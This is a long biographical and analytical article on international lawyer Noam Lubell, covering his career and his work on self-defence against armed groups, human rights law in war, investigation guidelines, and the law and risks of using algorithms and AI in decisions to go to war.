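# Noam Lubell: career and work on the law of armed conflict

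## Career: from human rights work to university leadership

Noam Lubell is Professor of International Law of Armed Conflict at the University of Essex. Since April 2026 he has also been its Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research, which puts him on the committee that runs the university. International lawyers know him mainly for a 2010 book on the use of force against armed groups abroad. He has since written on machine learning in war and on the harm to civilians that builds up over a whole conflict. In 2019 he and two colleagues wrote guidelines, co-published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), on how states should investigate violations of the laws of war.

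### Three bodies of law

Much of Lubell's writing concerns situations in which lawyers disagree about which law applies. Suppose, for example, that an armed group has carried out several deadly raids on one state from a camp in a neighboring state. The injured state sends aircraft across the border to bomb the camp, killing forty fighters and six people from a nearby village.

*Jus ad bellum* is the set of rules on when a state may use force. Its main text, the UN Charter, forbids states from using force against one another. Bombing a camp inside a neighbour's borders looks like a breach, even if none of the neighbour's soldiers are nearby. To justify it, the bombing state needs the neighbour's consent, the authority of the UN Security Council, or a valid claim of self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers take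 an armed attack to mean fairly serious violence, more than a scuffle at the border. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a non-state actor (an armed group or individual not acting for a state) can commit one.

Even a valid claim of self-defence has limits. Necessity allows a state to use force only if peaceful means, such as pressing the neighbour to close the camp, would not work, and to use no more force than it needs. Proportionality in self-defence limits the overall scale of the response. A few air strikes on the camp might be proportionate where an invasion of the whole country would not be.

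International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the sides fight, whoever started it. It applies only once an armed conflict exists. Almost any exchange of fire between two states counts as one. Fighting between a state and an armed group, or between armed groups, counts as a non-international armed conflict only if the violence is fairly intense and the groups are reasonably organised. If the raids and reprisals have crossed that line, the pilots may kill fighters in the camp without first trying to arrest them. They may not target the villagers, or attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the attack's concrete and direct military advantage. This last rule, proportionality in attack, depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so the deaths of six villagers do not by themselves show whether the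 attack was proportionate.

The word "proportionality" therefore has two meanings, which people outside the field often confuse. IHL applies it to each attack separately, while *jus ad bellum* applies it to the defensive use of force as a whole. A state could pass the IHL test on each of a thousand strikes and still use far more force overall than self-defence allows.

Human rights law sets out the duties a state owes to individuals, under treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights. In policing, its usual setting, an officer may shoot to kill only where strictly necessary to protect life, and must arrest a suspect if possible. Bombing a camp full of sleeping men would almost never meet that standard. But the bombing state can reply that it owes no such duties to people in a country it does not govern and has attacked only from the air, or that in wartime international humanitarian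 law (IHL) allows what human rights law would forbid. Neither reply is obviously right, and both recur throughout Lubell's career.

A state with a valid claim of self-defence may still commit a war crime in the way it bombs, while a state without one may breach the Charter but obey IHL by hitting only fighters. If the violence never amounted to an armed conflict, IHL does not apply and the pilots can rely only on something like the rules for police. Lubell considered the three bodies of law together in his 2010 book because they do not all apply in every situation and it is disputed which of them do, as the Hong Kong-based law scholar Fozia Nazir Lone explained in *Book Review*.

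### Posts and projects

Lubell took a BA in philosophy, then a master's degree and a doctorate in law. His doctoral thesis at Essex became his 2010 book. The University of Essex's profile, *Professor Noam Lubell*, doesn't date his early posts, though his publications help to place them. According to an earlier version of the profile, he worked for human rights organisations concerned with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as an outreach coordinator, an international law adviser and the director of a project on prisoners and detainees.

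His first listed article, from 2002, is about whether international law protects selective conscientious objectors, who refuse to fight in one war without objecting to all wars. In 2005 he published a chapter on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Israel's separation barrier, and in 2006 the BBC carried his guide to the main legal issues in the conflict.

In Israel, Lubell was a visiting research fellow at the Truman Institute, a peace research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and co-directed the International Law Amicus Curiae Clinic at the Concord Research Centre. An *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court, is an outsider to a case who offers the judges legal argument. Lubell later acted as one at the European Court of Human Rights.

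Lubell lectured at the Irish Centre for Human Rights in Galway, and from 2007 to 2011 he sat on the executive committee of Amnesty International's Irish section. With Michael Peel and Jonathan Beynon he wrote a 2009 handbook for health professionals on examining and documenting cases of torture. The Essex Human Rights Centre published it with the British Foreign Office, so he evidently kept his link with Essex while working elsewhere. By then he was also speaking regularly on how human rights law and IHL fit together, including at two 2005 events, in Oslo and The Hague, on the ICRC's large study of customary humanitarian law.

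The university dates his present employment from 2011 in *Setting Standards for Protection of Human Rights in Armed Conflict*, a case study it submitted to Britain's national research assessment. Lone, reviewing the book, introduced him as a Reader at Essex, the rank just below professor, who still taught at Galway as an adjunct. From 2010 to 2018 he was rapporteur of the International Law Association's committee on the use of force and helped write its final report. From 2013 to 2019 he held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy, a postgraduate institute for the law of war and human rights. He was also Head of the Law School at Essex from January 2014 to January 2017. In *Robin Geiß is the New Swiss IHL Chair* (2020), the Geneva Academy singled out the investigation guidelines from his work in the Swiss post.

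Lubell has also worked on drug policy, a less familiar part of his record. In 2014 the International Centre on Human Rights and Drug Policy named him as its academic adviser in *Prof Noam Lubell*. Essex lists several grants from those years for international guidelines on human rights and drug control, from funders including the Swiss government, the UN Development Programme and the German development agency. This work is related to his main subject, the law of armed conflict. In 2013 he gave a talk at Columbia University on whether that law applies to drug-related violence, which is also a question about when fighting with an organised group becomes a war.

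The University of Essex lists Lubell as Director of its Armed Conflict and Crisis Hub from January 2017. The Hub seems to have started slowly, since Lubell still called it new in *Our multidisciplinary approach to understanding global conflict* (2019). According to the university's *Essex Armed Conflict and Crisis Hub*, it is a network of staff from law, politics, history, media studies and other departments who research conflict and humanitarian crises, and offer consultancy and training to people who work in them. Its members include Natasha Lindstaedt, who studies authoritarian regimes and violent non-state actors, and Vasilios Ioakimidis, who has studied social work during conflict in Cyprus, Greece and Colombia. Students can join projects with humanitarian organisations. Lubell linked the Hub to a new master's degree in IHL, which he described as one of very few in the world.

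Lubell has been a visiting professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and has had a longer connection with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a large American research centre that does much of its work for the military. Hebrew University announced in *Noam Lubell* that he would spend 2017–2018 at the laboratory as a visiting scholar, working on the law and ethics of human enhancement, technology that improves a soldier's body or mind. He also worked on military AI and on protecting humanitarian missions in cyberspace as a Senior Research Fellow there.

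It is unclear whether he still holds that fellowship. His University of Essex profile describes it in the present tense, but the university's *International law expert appointed as Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research* (2026) uses the past tense. The profile already includes the April 2026 promotion, so it is not simply the older of the two. It also lists a 2025 grant from the laboratory for work on legal considerations in the use of AI-enabled systems in conflict, so the relationship lasted at least until then.

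Several of his doctoral students became his co-authors. Daragh Murray, who finished in 2014 with a thesis on the human rights obligations of armed groups, later wrote with him on machine learning. Nathan Derejko, whose thesis was on non-international armed conflict, worked with him on drones. Claire Simmons wrote her thesis on whether military investigations can be independent and impartial while she was helping to draft the guidelines on that subject.

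Lubell succeeded Chris Greer, who had been Pro-Vice-Chancellor since 2021. The job is to help develop and carry out the university's research strategy. In the same announcement, Lubell described the time as one of "current challenges in the sector". He took the post while leading a large project on cumulative civilian harm, funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public body.

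### Advising armies, experts and courts

Lubell has spent much of his time teaching and speaking to military lawyers. He spoke to the Royal Air Force's legal services about cyber war in 2015, and taught on the British Army Legal Services' operational law course each year from 2018 to 2020, covering cyber war, AI and the effect of human rights law. For NATO, he gave legal advisers a workshop in Geneva in 2017 on investigations during armed conflict, and spoke in 2020 on the legal problems of AI in military operations. He has also lectured at the US military academy at West Point and to Norwegian military prosecutors.

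The *Practitioners' Guide to Human Rights Law in Armed Conflict*, written for the same readership, came out in 2016. The University of Essex, in *A guide for the armed forces*, describes it as the first comprehensive practical guide to when and how human rights law applies in war. The book covers situations a military lawyer is likely to meet, including targeting, detention, occupation and cyber operations. Lubell's profile lists it among his books, under Murray's name.

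He has also belonged to expert groups convened by governments, the ICRC and the UN on the law of occupation, self-defence, the geographical scope of the battlefield and autonomous weapons. An early example is a 2007 meeting in Cleveland on detention without criminal charge during conflict and occupation, organised by Case Western Reserve and the ICRC. Such meetings matter because treaties change slowly, and states often work out what an old rule requires by talking to one another and to specialists. It is hard to say how much any one participant influenced the discussion.

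Lubell wrote an expert opinion for Israel's Supreme Court on the involuntary transfer of Palestinians from the West Bank to the Gaza Strip, which Essex lists without a date or case name. The court's best-known ruling on the practice is *Ajuri v. IDF Commander*, from 2002. The army wanted to send relatives of men involved in attacks to live in Gaza for two years. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power to deport people from occupied territory, but lets it assign someone a place of residence for imperative reasons of security. The judges treated the West Bank and Gaza as a single territory, so a move between them could count as assigned residence. They let the army move a brother and sister who had themselves helped an attacker, but not a third person whose part had been slight. They ruled that the army could not move someone who posed no danger merely to deter others.

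Lubell submitted *amicus* briefs in two cases at the European Court of Human Rights with Françoise Hampson, who had taught at Essex since 1983. Both cases involved the same arguments that the bombing state made in the camp example.

They filed the first in 2013, in *Hassan v. United Kingdom*. British troops had captured Tarek Hassan during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and held him for some days at a detention camp to establish whether he was a combatant or a security threat. Article 5 of the European Convention lists the only grounds on which a state may detain someone, and wartime internment is not among them. Britain had not derogated from the article, which would have formally suspended it for the emergency. The Geneva Conventions, however, allow a state to hold prisoners of war and dangerous civilians.

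In 2014 the court held that the Convention protected Hassan because he had been within Britain's jurisdiction while its troops held him, even though he was in Iraq. It then read Article 5 in the light of the Geneva Conventions and found no violation. Human rights law continued to apply, but IHL changed what it required. Four of the seventeen judges dissented on detention because they thought a state that wants to intern people has to derogate first. The majority also confined its reasoning to wars between states, so it did not settle the question of detention in non-international armed conflicts.

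Hampson and Lubell filed their brief in 2014 in *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, a case that arose from the five-day war of August 2008. The court gave judgment in January 2021. It held that Russia did not have jurisdiction over the people its forces shelled and bombed during the active fighting, from 8 to 12 August, because no state had effective control amid the chaos of battle. It found Russia responsible for killings, the burning of houses and the ill-treatment of detainees after the ceasefire, when Russia did have control. Under the court's reasoning on active fighting, the six villagers by the camp would probably have no claim under the European Convention over the bombing itself. Critics of the judgment, including some of the judges, objected that it withdraws protection when people most need it. The majority also held that Russia had to investigate deaths from the active phase, which seems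 odd because the court would not itself judge those killings.

### The 2019 investigation guidelines

Lubell had by then spent five years working on the duty to investigate. In 2014 he convened an expert workshop at the Geneva Academy. The project team recalled in *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, on the website Just Security, that the government and military lawyers who attended followed very different practices and could not agree even on where the duty came from. The ICRC joined the project in 2017, and its legal adviser Jelena Pejic became co-leader. She, Lubell and Simmons published 16 guidelines with commentary in September 2019.

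They call for an army to record its operations routinely, even when nothing has gone wrong, because a later inquiry may otherwise have nothing to work on. When a report or an outside allegation suggests a violation, someone has to assess it. A suspected war crime calls for a criminal investigation, which may end in a trial. Other violations can go to an administrative inquiry, which may lead to discipline or to changes in training and procedure. In either case, someone must at some point consider whether the state itself is responsible and whether the incident reflects a wider failure, such as a faulty weapon or a misunderstanding of the rules of engagement. The team had found that many states, even those with sophisticated systems, looked only for individual culprits.

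Independence is hard to ensure when an army investigates its own soldiers, because the commander whose orders are in question may oversee the inquiry. For suspected war crimes, the guidelines require an investigation by a law enforcement agency outside the chain of command, which can be the military police. In *Investigating LOAC violations* (2019), a former American military lawyer suspected that this requirement was *lex ferenda*, the law as its drafters would like it to be, and worried that hostile readers would present it as law already in force. The same writer considered the attention to systemic failures one of the project's main contributions.

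The guidelines exist in Arabic, French, Spanish and Russian, according to the Geneva Academy's *Investigating in Situations of Armed Conflict*, and their authors have been invited to train officials in several countries. The University of Essex claims in *Establishing guidelines for investigations during armed conflict* that the UN Secretary-General "endorsed" them as an international benchmark. The report it refers to (United Nations, 2020) only notes that the ICRC and the Academy had issued the guidelines and describes their contents. Essex also says they have influenced the military and judicial systems of different states, but does not name any.

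## Force against armed groups in other countries

### Human rights law in wartime

By 2005 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, had twice advised that human rights law continues to apply in war. In *Challenges in applying human rights law to armed conflict* (2005), Lubell told the lawyers who still disagreed that they were fighting a losing battle and "should lay down their arms". He was more interested in how courts and armies applied the two bodies of law that now governed the same killing, human rights law and the law of armed conflict. These had been written for different purposes, and he thought courts and armies often applied them badly.

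Part of the problem was that judges in the courts generally know human rights law better than the law of war. In February 2005 the European Court of Human Rights decided a case about Russian planes that attacked a convoy in Chechnya and killed civilians. Russia said its pilots had fired at trucks carrying armed men, but many witnesses said there were no such trucks. The judges asked whether the authorities had planned the operation to minimize lethal force. Lubell would have first asked whether the pilots had reason to think they were firing at a military target. If they didn't, the attack was unlawful. If they did, IHL might allow them to open fire at once, provided they took account of the risk to everyone nearby.

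Lubell compared international humanitarian law (IHL) and human rights law to languages. "Military objective" exists only in IHL and has no translation in human rights law. "Proportionality" causes more confusion because both languages use the word. It has one meaning in IHL, another in *jus ad bellum* and a third in human rights law, which weighs the force against its effect on the target. A police officer must therefore use the least force that will work. Under IHL, the death of a lawful target doesn't enter the calculation, so the proportionality rule doesn't protect an enemy soldier sleeping alone in a field from a sniper.

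Lubell's main example was a hypothetical state that has been fighting an armed group on its own territory for three years, in clashes that kill more than 900 people a year. Soldiers learn that members of the group are meeting in a village house, approach it and fire a rocket into the room, killing everyone in it and nobody else. The soldiers probably violated human rights law, because they should have tried to make arrests. Whether they violated IHL depends first on whether the clashes amount to an armed conflict, which one could argue either way, and then on the status of the people killed. Some lawyers treat members of an armed group like soldiers, whom the enemy may kill at any time. Others call them civilians who give up their protection for as long as they belong to the group, which has much the same effect. A third view is that they lose protection only while they are taking part in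 the fighting, in which case men at a meeting may well be protected from attack.

Lubell rejected letting human rights law prevail in every non-international armed conflict, because some civil wars are as large as wars between states, and no army would accept that its soldiers may fire only to save their own lives. He also rejected applying the IHL rules on force only above some higher level of violence. Human rights law traditionally places no direct duties on armed groups, so below that level civilians would lose the protection of rules that bind both sides. He proposed instead that soldiers with enough control of a situation to attempt an arrest must do so before they use lethal force. He admitted that this had no clear basis in IHL, and that people might then demand the same in wars between states, where armies would refuse. The ICRC took a related position in its 2009 guidance on civilians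 who take part in hostilities, and some military lawyers accused it of inventing a rule.

The article also covers rights that lawyers who work on armed conflict seldom discuss, such as the right to health. If an occupying state must give people under occupation the same health care as its own citizens, it may build a system that their government can't afford to maintain. Ending the occupation could then count as a step backwards on the right to health.

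In *Parallel Application of International Humanitarian Law and International Human Rights Law* (2007), Lubell called the joint application of the two bodies of law "now almost undisputed". He thought two questions were still far from settled: how far human rights law reaches abroad, and how to use *lex specialis*, the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one, when the two bodies of law conflict. He also listed the "war on terror" among the difficulties, and many of the cases in his book came from it.

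### Self-defence when the host state is not responsible

Lubell (2010), in *Extraterritorial Use of Force Against Non-State Actors*, examined force that a state uses abroad, on its own initiative, against people who don't act for another state. Such force ranges from abducting one suspect to a full-scale military campaign. After the attacks of September 2001, many people argued that the old rules didn't fit these operations. According to Bridget Dunne's (2011) review of the book, Lubell argues that the existing rules are sufficient with some clarification, and that a new category of conflict would give states a way to avoid duties they already have.

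He began with *jus ad bellum*. Suppose the neighbour in the camp example neither sent nor helped the raiders but can't control its border region. On the traditional view, which the ICJ implied in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), an armed attack must come from a state or from a group whose conduct the law attributes to a state. The injured state could then fight the raiders on its own territory but couldn't attack the camp.

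Lubell argued that a state attacked by an armed group may strike the group's camp in a neighbouring country if that country is unable or unwilling to act. Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence, doesn't specify who must commit the armed attack, and states have long used force against groups abroad. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States to destroy the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) cites Lubell's book for its analysis of more recent practice, including Turkish and Iranian operations against Kurdish groups in Iraq and Ethiopia's operations in Somalia. Necessity and proportionality still limit what the injured state may do, and it can't easily justify force on other grounds. Lone reported that the book rejects forcible countermeasures, in which a state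 answers another's breach of the law with force, and allows only narrow exceptions such as hot pursuit.

The strongest objection to using force against an armed group in a neighbouring state is that the bombs fall on the territory of a state that attacked nobody. Powerful states rarely let others bomb them, so most of the harm will fall on weak ones. But the traditional rule requires the injured state to put up with raids that nobody across the border will stop. The two sides disagree about which state should suffer for the neighbour's weakness, and the wording of Article 51 doesn't settle the question.

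Lubell therefore had to rely heavily on customary law, which forms when states behave consistently in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Dunne, then a law student in Tasmania, complained in her friendly review that he never sets out the requirements of custom, so it is sometimes hard to see how his evidence supports his position. His reliance on custom makes this criticism more serious than her review suggests. A list of cross-border raids shows that states carry them out, but is not enough to show that other states accepted them as lawful. The American law professor Kenneth Anderson (2011), in *"Extraterritorial Use of Force Against Non-State Actors," by Noam Lubell*, praised Lubell's attention to what states actually do, which Anderson considered rare among academics.

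### War, targets and the reach of human rights law

If the injured state may use force, it must still determine whether IHL applies. A cross-border fight between a state and an armed group can be a non-international armed conflict, despite the name, because the classification depends mainly on who is fighting. Lubell thought the existing threshold for such conflicts was flexible enough to cover transnational terrorism. He argued at length against the claim that global terrorism had created a new type of war outside the existing rules.

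He was more cautious about who may be targeted. By 2010 the ICRC had proposed that an army may attack members of an armed group at any time if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that their regular job is to fight. Human rights advocates and military lawyers both objected. Anderson found Lubell even-handed in reporting this argument, and the book as a whole "exceedingly restrained about offering a view". Dunne found a consistent argument throughout the book. The descriptions are compatible, since Lubell is firm that the existing rules cover these operations but less willing to settle disputes about them.

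Lubell turns last to human rights law. States clearly keep some of their human rights duties when they occupy territory or run a prison abroad, but it is harder to tell whether those duties apply to air strikes. In *Banković* (2001) the European Court refused to hear a claim over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because the bombing hadn't brought the victims within the attacking states' jurisdiction. Lubell pointed out in 2005 that if only ground troops can give a state control, it can avoid censure by bombing from the air. He was drawn to a test based on whether the state controlled the circumstances that led to the violation, even if it didn't control the territory. Lone thought he underestimated how hard it is to hold one state accountable for violations inside another.

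### One killing under three bodies of law

A strike can pass one legal test and still fail the others, as a case from Yemen shows. On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone fired a missile at a vehicle in a remote part of the country and killed six men, one of them a suspected senior member of al-Qaeda. Yemen knew of the operation, according to media reports that the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell mentions. Lubell considers targeted killings in Yemen in his concluding chapter.

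The strike did not breach the UN Charter if Yemen agreed to it. If Yemen merely knew about it, the United States needed a claim of self-defence. The United States had suffered an armed attack in 2001, but it also had to show that this strike was necessary. Chesney (2011), in *Who May Be Killed*, applied the necessity requirement to a later target in Yemen, the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. Under that requirement, the United States could not attack him if Yemen was able and willing to deal with him itself.

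Even if the strike passes that test, it doesn't follow that it was part of an armed conflict. There was no sustained fighting between the United States and al-Qaeda in Yemen at the time, so IHL applied only if the men belonged to the conflict in Afghanistan or to a worldwide one. If it did apply, the senior man may well have been a lawful target. The status of the other five has to be assessed separately. Each was either a lawful target too or a civilian, whose expected death the attackers had to weigh against the military value of killing the senior man.

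If IHL didn't apply, the killing had to meet the standard for police use of lethal force, and a missile fired at men driving through a desert will rarely meet it. Yemen's consent wouldn't change this, because Yemen couldn't lawfully have blown up the car itself and so couldn't authorise another state to do it. The United States could still argue, as it long has, that its duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights don't extend outside its territory.

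Conversely, the strike might have breached the Charter, because Yemen could have arrested the six men, even if all of them were lawful targets under IHL.

Anderson was particularly interested in strikes that are lawful self-defence but are not part of an armed conflict, which he calls "naked" self-defence. He credited Lubell with taking the possibility seriously. Anderson described the American position as holding that the basic principles of the law of war govern every use of force, whether or not there is technically an armed conflict. This may add restraints, but if it also brings in IHL's permission to kill without attempting an arrest, a state can rely on that permission without having to show that an armed conflict exists.

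### How far a war extends and how close a threat must be

The Yemen case leaves open whether there was a single worldwide armed conflict with al-Qaeda. Lubell next addressed this question in "The War against Al-Qaeda", a 2012 book chapter. He concluded that there was no such conflict, because the network was too loose to be one party to a war everywhere it had followers. Lawyers therefore have to classify the violence in each place on its own facts, and some of it, as in Afghanistan, clearly amounted to armed conflict.

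"A Global Battlefield?" (2013), written with Nathan Derejko, considers where IHL applies to drone strikes. Lubell and Derejko argued that IHL also applies when fighting spills into a neighbouring country, but they rejected the idea that the battlefield follows a suspect wherever he goes. In their view, a strike far from the fighting needs a real connection to the conflict, and the attacking state must still satisfy *jus ad bellum*.

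Lubell's 2015 chapter "The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World" deals with attacks that haven't happened yet. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an armed attack is imminent. But when a group is secretive, the last good chance to stop an attack may come weeks before it, when nobody knows the date or the target. Some governments and scholars have therefore wanted to loosen the imminence requirement. Lubell argued for keeping it in any doctrine that allows a state to strike first, because otherwise a vague fear that a group may attack one day would be enough. The drawback is that a state may have to wait while its chances of stopping the attack get worse.

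"Fragmented Wars" (2017) concerns armed groups spread over several countries, as Islamic State was. A state fighting such a group in one country has to establish its right to use force in each new territory. It then has to ask whether the fighting there is part of the existing conflict or is separate and may not have reached the threshold of armed conflict. Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, quote Lubell on the "supposed new condition" that the host state be unwilling or unable to act. The phrase fits his general position that no new rule is needed because the existing requirement of necessity already covers this.

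### The International Law Association's report

The International Law Association, founded in 1873, is a private body with no formal authority to say what the law is. Its committee on the use of force had 38 members from 21 national branches. Lubell, the rapporteur, and Michael Wood, the chair, prepared the draft.

On armed groups, the report gives much the same reasoning as the book. It describes self-defence as "a right triggered by an act, rather than the actor". The International Law Association holds that any strike on foreign territory without consent, however brief or precise, falls under the Charter's prohibition on force. It rejects some lawyers' argument that force *within* a state need not be force *against* it, which they had used to avoid the problem of the host state. The attacking state therefore needs a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's authority. Self-defence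 allows it to fight the group but not to attack the host state's own army or government, even if the host broke other rules by sheltering the group.

The report treats the "unable or unwilling" test as part of necessity. Where possible, the injured state must first give the host a chance to stop the attacks through its police or other lawful means. If the host fails, any force must still be proportionate, which under the report means weighing its harmful effects against the aims of the defence. The response to a small raid isn't automatically limited to the same scale, but even a large raid doesn't justify "all-out" war to destroy the enemy. The report also finds "reason to accept" anticipatory force against a specific, imminent armed attack if there are objective signs of it, and cites Lubell's chapter on the meaning of imminence.

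Not all of this is settled law. The report finds "growing recognition" of a right of self-defence against armed groups, and its best evidence is the letters that nine states, including Turkey, Britain and Norway, sent to the Security Council about their operations against Islamic State in Syria. But in *The ILA's 2018 report on aggression and the use of force*, Lubell and Wood list the subject among those on which the report only reflects the state of the debate. The association's conference in Sydney commended the report and endorsed four of its conclusions, none of which mentions armed groups. One of them is that the world needs political will, not new rules on the use of force, which is close to what Lubell argued in 2010.

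### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Scholars have not come much closer to agreement. In *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019) describe a debate that people often oversimplify as one between "restrictivists" and "expansionists". In *Save in the Common Interest*, Stahn accepts that the wording of Article 51 permits self-defence against armed groups, but criticises how far states have extended it since 2001.

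The German international lawyer Claus Kreß sat on the association's committee and drafted material for its report. In *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond* (January 2026), he wrote that this was still among the most controversial questions in the law on the use of force. He found no general practice, accepted by states as law, that would settle it, and noted that the ICJ has not abandoned its reading in *Nicaragua*. Writing about Gaza, he argues that even if Palestine was a state on 7 October 2023, Hamas's attack can't legally be attributed to it, because the Palestinian Authority didn't control Hamas. Israel's right of self-defence therefore depends on whether an attack by a non-state group can trigger that right. South Africa separately objects that a state can't claim self-defence against an attack from territory it occupies. Kreß replies that Israel no longer occupied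 Gaza in the required sense, though many lawyers think it did.

When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it relied on attribution, arguing that Iran's "substantial involvement" in attacks by Hamas and other groups made them an armed attack by Iran. This argument is closer to the traditional rule, and Israel needed something like it to justify striking a state. Kreß observes that Israel didn't explain its standard for attribution or supply the facts about 7 October. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas officials in Qatar, apparently while they were in ceasefire negotiations. Under the International Law Association's approach, Israel would have to show that Qatar was unable or unwilling to stop attacks from its territory, which looks difficult because Qatar was mediating the talks.

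Legal opinion on human rights law has moved towards Lubell's position. Lawyers now regard it as "firmly established" that human rights law applies alongside IHL, according to *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. The law on air strikes abroad, a harder question, has also shifted since *Georgia v. Russia (II)*. In July 2025 the European Court held that Russia did have jurisdiction over people in Ukraine whom its forces had attacked, including during active fighting. The judges gave weight to the scale and planning of Russia's campaign, so it is unclear whether the ruling would help the family of someone killed by a single drone.

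## Artificial intelligence and other new military technology

### Lawful targets in cyber war

The principle of distinction in international humanitarian law requires armies to direct their attacks only at military objectives. Treaty law defines attacks as "acts of violence", which covers bombing a tax office but perhaps not deleting its records, since nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt. A lawyer could also argue that data isn't an "object", so the ban on attacking civilian objects doesn't protect it. In *Lawful Targets in Cyber Operations*, Lubell (2013) broadly concluded that the principle of distinction applies to cyber operations, though the existing definitions leave doubt about which operations it restricts.

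States still disagree on both points. *International Humanitarian Law Cyber Operations Divergent Interpretations* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, contrasts governments that read these terms narrowly with those that read them broadly. One of its test cases is an operation that deletes data.

### Algorithms and the decision to go to war

In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), Deeks, Lubell and Murray examined what happens when a government relies on algorithms to decide whether to use force at all, a question of *jus ad bellum*. Most of the legal debate about AI in war concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human action.

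Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, introduced *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (2018) with a scenario from a New York Times blog. An Estonian soldier on patrol at the Russian border trips, and his rifle goes off. A Russian robot registers the shots as an attack. Within a second, it and an Estonian robot have opened fire, and a dozen soldiers are dead or injured. The blog was mainly about whether robots should fire at people, but Deeks was more interested in whether such systems could take two states into a war that neither government had chosen. She and her co-authors thought theirs was the first project on AI in the resort to force.

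Deeks and colleagues expected governments to use machine learning first to judge threats. If the law lets a state strike before an imminent attack, the state needs to know how likely the attack is. An algorithm might estimate how often preparations such as moving missile launchers lead to violence. It might also compare the damage the state would suffer by waiting too long with the damage it would do by striking when there was no real threat. They doubted that political and military leaders made this sort of calculation in any detail, although health services do so routinely. In 2018 the UN, the CIA and the Pentagon were already searching public data for signs of coming conflict.

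Machines were most likely to act by themselves in cyber defence. As far as the three authors knew, most systems in 2018 only blocked intruders or disconnected themselves from the network. But a cyber attack can be over before a person has understood it, so they expected some states to add an automatic counter-attack. Programmers would have to write software that could classify an incoming operation as an armed attack or something less serious, select a matching response, and keep that response necessary and proportionate. If two states had such systems, they could be in an armed conflict without immediately knowing it. The authors compared this to the stock market crash of 2010, in which automatic trading programs reacted to one another. They also pointed out that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not cover autonomous cyber systems.

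Algorithms could also help assess necessity and proportionality in self-defence. One algorithm might calculate whether measures short of force would stop an attack, or show that bombing a single command centre would do more to stop it than bombing a missile site. Another could predict the effects of the response.

An aggressor could also exploit these systems. Suppose it breaks into the computers that run a third state's power grid and attacks its victim from there. The victim's automatic defence strikes back at the apparent source and damages the grid. The third state retaliates, and the aggressor has started a war between two other countries. It could also plant fake communications and forged videos for the victim's algorithm to pick up as evidence. Armies have long used false flags, but an automatic defence is easier to provoke once the aggressor knows what triggers it.

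### Why the algorithms might be wrong

Machine learning finds correlations in past cases, but states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and these differ so much that one may reveal little about the next. A government may also move troops to the border as a bluff. Cyber attacks are easier to detect because they leave recognisable patterns in network traffic.

The law is also hard to put into code. A programmer would have to turn "contested and malleable concepts" like necessity into a series of yes-or-no decisions. American agencies had already struggled to do this with the rules on welfare benefits and on who may board a plane. States also disagree about the rules of international law, and a new government may change its state's view. A state that reads the UN Charter permissively would train its system on different examples than a cautious state would, and either might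 build in mistaken beliefs about a rival.

When several algorithms work together, a small error can grow. One program might rate a neighbour's military exercise as slightly more hostile than it is. A second uses that rating to estimate the risk of attack, and a third uses the estimate to rank possible responses. Ministers still make the final decision, but the first error may already have removed a peaceful option from their list.

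People also tend to accept a machine's answer even when their own experience contradicts it. Deeks and colleagues expected this automation bias to be worse in decisions about war, because a leader who wrongly overrules a warning may have left the country open to attack. They recommended training people to resist the bias.

Even a correct recommendation from an AI system may be hard to defend. A neural network, a common form of machine learning, sets its own weights for the information it receives, so its designers may not know whether troop movements mattered more than social media chatter. A state that uses force must justify this to the Security Council, its allies and the public, who won't accept "We went to war because the computer told us to". The authors therefore thought it dangerous for a system to report only that an attack was 90 per cent likely. They thought it should also show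 the satellite images and past behaviour behind that figure, so that officials can see what is missing. A well-designed system, they thought, might even explain a decision better than an official who relies on intuition.

### An attack with no known attacker

In the article's hardest example, software running on servers in State A causes deadly explosions in State B's power stations and military installations. The two states are on bad terms. State A denies designing or controlling the software, and State B can't prove otherwise. A third state or an armed group may be responsible, but State A refuses to shut the software down. The question is whether State B may fire a missile at the server farm if it can't contain the damage any other way.

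State B knows only where the harm is coming from, whereas the injured state in Lubell's 2010 book knew which armed group had attacked it but could not blame its neighbour. Deeks and colleagues did not answer the question, but asked what extra limits should apply if the answer is yes.

State B has a fair case for using force in self-defence under the International Law Association's report, which Lubell was finishing at about the same time. The report bases the right of self-defence on the attack, regardless of who carried it out, and State A is plainly unwilling to stop this one. Necessity would still require State B to try disabling the servers remotely before using a missile. Proportionality would require it to consider everyone else who relies on the servers, which might include a hospital in State A.

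But if State B doesn't know who wrote the software, it can't be confident that destroying the servers will end the attack, because there may be copies elsewhere. It also can't rule out that someone chose those servers to provoke a strike on State A. These doubts support the paper's distinction between stopping the attack and doing anything more. A state that can't identify its attacker may be entitled to stop the attack but not to take wider measures that would otherwise be proportionate.

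### Human control and state responsibility

Deeks and colleagues criticised the usual answer to worries about autonomous weapons, that people must keep "meaningful human control" over them, as "deceptively alluring but substantively vague and unhelpful". Supporters had tried to define such control by the person's role, the information available to them and how effectively they control the system, but each of these can be interpreted in different ways. The phrase is even less useful for a decision to go to war, because a president may have full formal control of the decision and still depend entirely on machine-made estimates.

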